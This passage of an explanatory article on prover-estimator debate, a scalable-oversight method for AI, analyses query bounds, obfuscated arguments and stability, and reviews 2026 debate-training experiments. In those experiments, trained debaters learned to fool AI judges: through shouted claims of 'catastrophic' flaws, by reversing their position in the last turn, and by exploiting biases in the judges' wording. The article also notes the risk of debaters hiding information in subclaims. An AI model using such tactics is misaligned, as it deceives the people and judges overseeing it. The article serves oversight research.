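| Majority of 9, all true | 9 | 1.8 | 127,482 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 billion |
| Majority of 99, of which 66 are true | 99 | about 4 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^91 |

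The ρ^20 column gives the order of magnitude of the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal. If Bob attacked a random subclaim in each round, as in ordinary recursive debate, this would take about q^20 debates. Prover-estimator debate therefore reduces billions of debates to thousands for the majority of three, but saves nothing when both of two subclaims are needed.

The 99 papers make a stable argument, but as the last column shows, a Bob who had to track every combination of their answers would be impossibly large. The 2025 construction for independent evidence needed even wider splits, with on the order of c · (8/ε)^c subclaims for an argument with about n^c parts. With ε = 0.1 and c = 2, this gives 12,800 subclaims, ignoring constants that the paper does not state. The number of combinations is then 2^12,800, which has more than 3,800 digits.

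The query bound also depends on η. For the equilibrium result, η must be ε/ρ^(d+1), so the factor 1/η² grows as ρ^(2d+2). The bound can therefore grow more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than q. A majority of three just meets this condition, since ρ² is 2.25 and q is 3. But with 20 rounds and ε = 0.01, the bound for one whole debate is still about 3 × 10^18 × n queries, while the full argument has only 3.5 billion bottom-level claims. The saving that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove appears only for much larger arguments.

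These figures are upper bounds with unknown constants, and a trained network could find good probabilities with far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob must be anywhere near this large when ρ is constant.

### What the authors leave open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether every protocol of this kind needs stability, or how often people's arguments about real questions have it. They also point out that their guarantees hold only on average, so a judge may rule for the wrong debater in a particular debate, and the payoffs favour honesty only over many questions. They think an average-case analysis is necessary but have not proved that it is.

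The results also assume that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. When asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to attend to Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer a debate in ways Bob could not defend against.

People can also judge the final claims wrongly. Irving described debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation made up of human judgements. If those judgements share a bias, the full computation may give a bad answer, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an open problem, along with the risk that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

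For experiments with language models, they recommend using the general features of the protocol instead of copying it exactly. Bob could get his probabilities by sampling several answers from a model, or by using the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". Developers would train Bob several times for each time they train Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. The theorem describes what happens once both players have reached an equilibrium, not how to get there. In an experiment in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the trained agents settled on degenerate strategies instead.

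## How far probability estimates replace a committed trace

In prover-estimator debate, nobody sends a hash, and Alice can write her next subclaims after seeing Bob's latest probability estimate. But if Bob plays well, she gains almost nothing on average by waiting to see his estimate. The table compares this protocol with refereed delegation in which each server commits to its whole trace before the search.

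| | Refereed delegation with a committed trace | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every server | Bob in every round, Alice to her opening answer and to her evidence in the last round |
| To what | One state for each step | Bob to a probability for each subclaim, Alice to one answer for each question about the evidence |
| By what means | A collision-resistant hash | Bob by a payment for inconsistency, Alice by questions to a copy that has not seen the debate |
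| Who must locate the error | The honest server | Alice, who must find a wrong probability |
| Does a false step come to light? | Yes, the referee runs it | Often not |
| What the guarantee covers | Each dispute | The average over many debates |

### What holds Bob to his numbers

Bob cannot change his probability for a subclaim once Alice has picked it for the next round. If he gave it 0.6, Alice said that was too low, and his later probabilities imply 0.9, she earns 0.3 times the stake on average.

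A hash makes a change practically impossible, whereas this payment only penalizes it. The penalty is small for small changes, so moving from 0.6 to 0.61 costs Bob a thirtieth as much as moving from 0.6 to 0.9. Alice must also name the direction of the change before she sees the new numbers. Suppose Bob's first number is 0.5 and his later numbers imply 0.9 in half of all debates and 0.1 in the other half, with no pattern that she can predict. He contradicts himself every time, but Alice earns nothing on average, whereas a server that sent two different hashes for one step would be caught immediately.

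An honest Bob benefits from this leniency because he may learn something from how Alice splits a claim and change his estimate. If she could not have predicted whether his estimate would rise or fall, the change brings him no penalty on average.

### Where the protocol binds Alice

Alice has to stand by her initial answer, but she writes each round's subclaims after seeing Bob's probability for the claim. She can therefore support the claim one way if his probability is high and another way if it is low.

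She loses this freedom in the last round, where a copy of her that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain each bit of this evidence separately, so her answers form a single table, as they do under cross-examination. The soundness proof depends on this table, because without it the final claims would have no fixed truth for Bob's probabilities to match.

The bridge dispute shows why. The bridge can carry 40 tonnes. Alice claims that it is safe under normal load and that fair-day traffic, which reaches 60 tonnes, is a normal load. Suppose that a copy of Alice, when asked for the largest normal load in tonnes, answers 30 seven times in ten and 60 otherwise. Bob does not need to find out which meaning she has in mind:

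| Copy's answer | Claim 1: safe under normal load | Claim 2: fair-day traffic is normal | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes | True | False | 0.7 |
| 60 tonnes | False | True | 0.3 |

The two claims are never true together, so Bob can give Alice's conclusion a probability of 0 without contradicting himself. The first claim turns out true seven times in ten and the second three times in ten, as Bob estimated, so Alice earns nothing on average by taking either to the judge.

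If the copy could see the debate, Alice would pick the second claim, say that 0.3 was too low and have the copy answer 60. She would earn 0.7 every time. A copy that saw only the claim it was supporting could also cheat, by answering 30 for the first claim and 60 for the second. The copy must therefore be asked only about the figure. This resolves an ambiguity that a hash of Alice's report would leave open.

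### Who has to find the error

Prover-estimator debate moves the task of finding an error from Bob to Alice, who usually cannot do it if her argument is obfuscated.

An honest Alice has more to do than before, because she must know the answer to every subclaim to find where Bob's error is largest. An honest server gets the equivalent knowledge by running the program. Alice has no such procedure for questions about bridge safety or the quality of a study, so the theorem assumes she knows the answers.

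The debate often ends without anyone seeing a false step. Suppose an obfuscated argument starts from a false claim and splits every claim in two for 20 rounds, leaving 2^20 (1,048,576) final claims, one of them false. Bob gives each a 1/2^20 chance of being false. Alice picks one and says Bob's probability that it is true is too low. In all but about one debate in a million, the judge finds that the claim is true, and Alice earns 1/2^20.

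An honest Alice with an argument of the same shape is guaranteed an average of only 1/2^21. The dishonest Alice scores twice that in almost every debate, and her gains cancel out only because she loses almost 1 in the rare debate that reaches the false claim. Someone who read one transcript would usually see a true claim, a correct ruling and a tiny gain for the dishonest Alice. After a computation dispute, by contrast, anyone with the record can rerun the disputed step and confirm the verdict.

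Li and colleagues show that a protocol can handle obfuscation without relying on averages. They claim worst-case guarantees, and their protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. In the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, honesty only has to be Alice's best choice given how Bob will respond to her.

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers every case, but by their lower bound, a single debate can need on the order of ρ^d human judgements, or 64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels. Prover-estimator debate needs only one ruling per debate but spreads roughly the same amount of checking over many debates.

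### Does this amount to commitment?

There is a good case that Bob's probabilities serve the same purpose as a committed trace. In Truebit, the Solver posts several state hashes before the Challenger says which one is wrong. Bob likewise gives probabilities for all the subclaims before Alice chooses which one to pursue. If the Solver cheats, each stretch of the computation that the search keeps must contain an error. Similarly, if Bob is wrong about the main question, he must also be wrong about some subclaim or be penalized for contradicting himself. His error can shrink in every round, but the stakes grow to compensate.

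The soundness theorem also covers every strategy Alice could use, including ones that adapt each split to Bob's last probability. Nehab and Teixeira made each team fix its states before a search so that nobody could gain by adapting them later. If Bob's probabilities remove any gain from adapting, Alice does not need to commit to her argument.

Unlike Truebit, which binds the party whose answer is in dispute, prover-estimator debate mainly binds the party checking the answer. The record of a debate shows only the path it took, so an auditor cannot examine Alice's whole case, including how she would have defended the subclaims she did not pursue. She may also split the claim differently in the next debate on the same question.

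The protection also depends on Bob's skill. In a computation dispute, an honest server wins by running the program, whatever the cheating server does. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody can run, so training has to produce a good enough Bob some other way.

A consistency payment can also punish an honest Bob if the judges are inconsistent. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. He thought Alice could then catch Bob either disagreeing with the judges or contradicting himself.

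Suppose judges accept a cheerful wording of some claim 80% of the time and a gloomy wording with the same meaning 40% of the time. Alice waits for Bob's probability for the claim and then restates it in whichever wording is further from his number:

| Bob's probability | Alice's restatement | Judges accept it | Bob's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Cheerful | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Either | 80% or 40% | 0.2 |
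| 0.8 | Gloomy | 40% | 0.4 |

Bob can admit the discrepancy at once and be penalised for the inconsistency, or keep his number and be penalised when the judge rules. He does best with 0.6 but still loses 0.2 times the stake. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each claim has one correct answer. That assumption holds for a program's step rule but may not hold for human judgement.

Probability estimates can therefore remove the advantage of changing an argument late, provided that Bob is good enough and the judges are consistent, but they don't commit a debater to one argument. That may be enough for training, where only the average reward matters, but it is much less useful for deciding whether one particular bridge is safe.

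### Correct arguments that lose

Alice can still lose with a correct argument if it depends on many exact steps. The bill in Nehab and Teixeira's energy market is right only if all ten billion instructions are executed correctly. Refereed delegation settles a dispute about the bill in 34 rounds by halving the disputed computation each time. A prover-estimator debate with the same 34 splits would have a ρ of 2 in each round, so training would need on the order of 2^34, or 17 billion, debates to get a useful signal.

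Exactness helps the referee because a single wrong bit changes the hash, but it hurts Alice because Bob can express a small amount of doubt about each of many steps.

Arguments do better when their conclusions don't depend on a small group of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time and measure how much the conclusion changes. In their pull-request example, Bob estimates where bugs are likely from the structure of the code. Alice must then supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob is unsure about each test.

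But if all the tests rely on the same faulty configuration file, they can all be wrong together. The protocol does not check for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking judges about individual pieces of evidence cannot establish that the pieces are independent. That requires other information, such as how the evidence was produced.

This matters for safety if a protocol uses majority votes to make an argument stable, as the 2025 paper proposed. An unstable argument normally only makes an honest Alice lose. But replacing single judgements with votes creates a new argument, and this is guaranteed to have the same answer as the original only if the evidence is independent. Otherwise, the protocol could reward a wrong answer. The corrected paper dropped the result.

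*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows how to calculate how often, at worst, most of the evidence can be wrong, using only the error rate of a single piece and the correlation between pairs. If each piece is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the majority of a very large number of pieces can still be wrong in about 0.23% of cases. If the pieces were fully independent, that figure would approach zero.

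The post suggests estimating the correlation from the same prover's past debates and rejecting the vote if the possible error is too large, but a dishonest prover could build up a clean record first. A referee in a computation dispute does not have this problem, because one honest server is enough even if all the others share the same fault.

### The exchange over the 2025 result

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, Barnes praised the technical work in a comment, but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims recursively. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

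Barnes thought the problem might be rare in practice, either because her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims or because most things that debaters know might have a compact, stable argument. But she found it easy to think of exceptions, and mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without seeing any translated texts.

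She also hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. They would know where to find a flaw in a proof that a primality test works, but not in a long list of intervals said to contain no factors. Such a protocol would let a judge trust some honest arguments that are long and unstable.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, asked why the result should not change people's views. He argued that obfuscated arguments should be a problem only for completeness, the guarantee that an honest Alice can win. If so, he expected the result to be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He also asked whether Barnes's concern was that the theorem proves only that a suitable small Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

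Barnes replied that she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. She had always considered obfuscation a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The two agreed that completeness was the issue but drew different conclusions. A judge who ignores all long arguments is never fooled by one but also learns nothing from them. Prover-estimator debate improves on that judge only for true claims that Alice can support with a stable argument, and nobody has measured how many such claims there are. The later correction somewhat strengthens Barnes's side. She had suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have made their arguments more stable by using independent lines of evidence, but the corrected definition no longer guarantees that this would work.

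Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem. The judge does not see the proof and must decide whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct. The debaters must therefore argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

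### Training language models in the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou describe their 2026 experiment as the first full implementation of the protocol with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose passages often run to several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Alice split the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, Bob gave a probability for each, and Alice chose which one to pursue. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority vote.

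Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated Bob in each one, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0). Under the theory, Bob should adapt to Alice, so they updated her only every fifth iteration, by reinforcement learning.

Neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, Bob's estimates were close to 0.5 at every level, although he could read the passage. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. An eight-billion-parameter model also showed no clear improvement after 120 iterations, which took four days.

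Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what agents can learn from this kind of training, and they write that the agents settled on degenerate strategies. However, their measurements show that Alice's model hardly moved from its starting point, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the model barely learned and so had not settled on any strategy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which equilibrium better training would reach.

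Guan and Hou also tested a simplified game in which the judge models' verdicts on the subclaims determined both players' rewards. In the actual protocol, Alice earns her rewards between rounds from contradictions in Bob's numbers, and nobody needs to know the truth until the last round. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and included no arguments built to hide a flaw. They acknowledge these limits, along with their use of small models. Their results suggest that the game is hard to learn, but the experiments do not test the theorem's conditions.

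### Debate training without probabilities

Most of the other experiments from 2026 use a simpler game in which Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it and a judge accepts or rejects it. In August, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) described how a Google DeepMind team trained language models in this way on competition mathematics, with a language model as the judge. In a comparison run, Alice trained without an opponent.

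Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions rose briefly and then fell, because Alice had learned to fool the judge. With Bob, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. If those two accuracies were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach about 69%.

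Bob also learned to fool the judge. He wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's answer for what he called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his visible replies, accuracy collapsed. The debater prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* allows 150 words, not counting hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training. However, they worry that the word limit could also prevent him from explaining a real flaw.

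A set of training runs from July 2026 shows how Bob can exploit the lack of any binding. Two copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated mathematics problems before a weaker Llama judge. Alice's accuracy rose during training, and it ended up between that of a run with no opponent and that of a run trained on the correct answers. But after about 50 steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. In the longer version of the game, Bob had learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct and then to condemn it in his last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. (There was only one run of each kind.)

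In prover-estimator debate, Bob would lose reward for such a reversal. If he gave the solution a 0.9 chance of being correct and his next numbers implied 0.1, Alice would earn 0.8 times the stake if she had expected the change. Neither of these training experiments used probabilities or consistency payments, so neither tests the theory, but they do show that the problem the payments address arises in practice.

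Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at whether Bob needs to adapt to Alice. It simulated training instead of training any models. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then favoured the samples that did best with a weaker judge. One question took about 52,500 calls to the debaters' model and cost around $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

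On programming tasks, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped with visual puzzles but made formal proofs in Lean worse, where giving Alice extra time to think was more useful. Selecting the best critiques made no significant difference.

This seems to conflict with the theory, where the soundness guarantee depends on Bob having adapted to Alice. But the sampling was too noisy to detect a small benefit, and the questions may have been too easy to require an adapted Bob. The game also didn't involve splitting claims into subclaims or using probabilities. Arcadia Alignment lists protocols that encourage splitting as future work.

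*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that rebuttals gave no benefit on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. The judge did equally well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening speech. The critic could agree with the solution instead of attacking it. This is again a simplified game, and with so little back-and-forth a debater has few chances to shift position.

All of these experiments used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' opinions before and after the debate to separate what they learned from what they already believed. Because people corrected their judgements and weaker models did not, results from weak AI judges may underestimate how well debate would work with people. This is relevant to prover-estimator debate, which relies on a sound judgement in its last round, although the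 study did not test how debaters choose subclaims or assign probabilities to them.

In the 2025 exchange, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hoped to build datasets designed to expose them. Guan and Hou would add deep debates with hidden flaws only after Bob's estimates are reliable on simpler debates. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question. She would ask whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether they do significantly better than a baseline.
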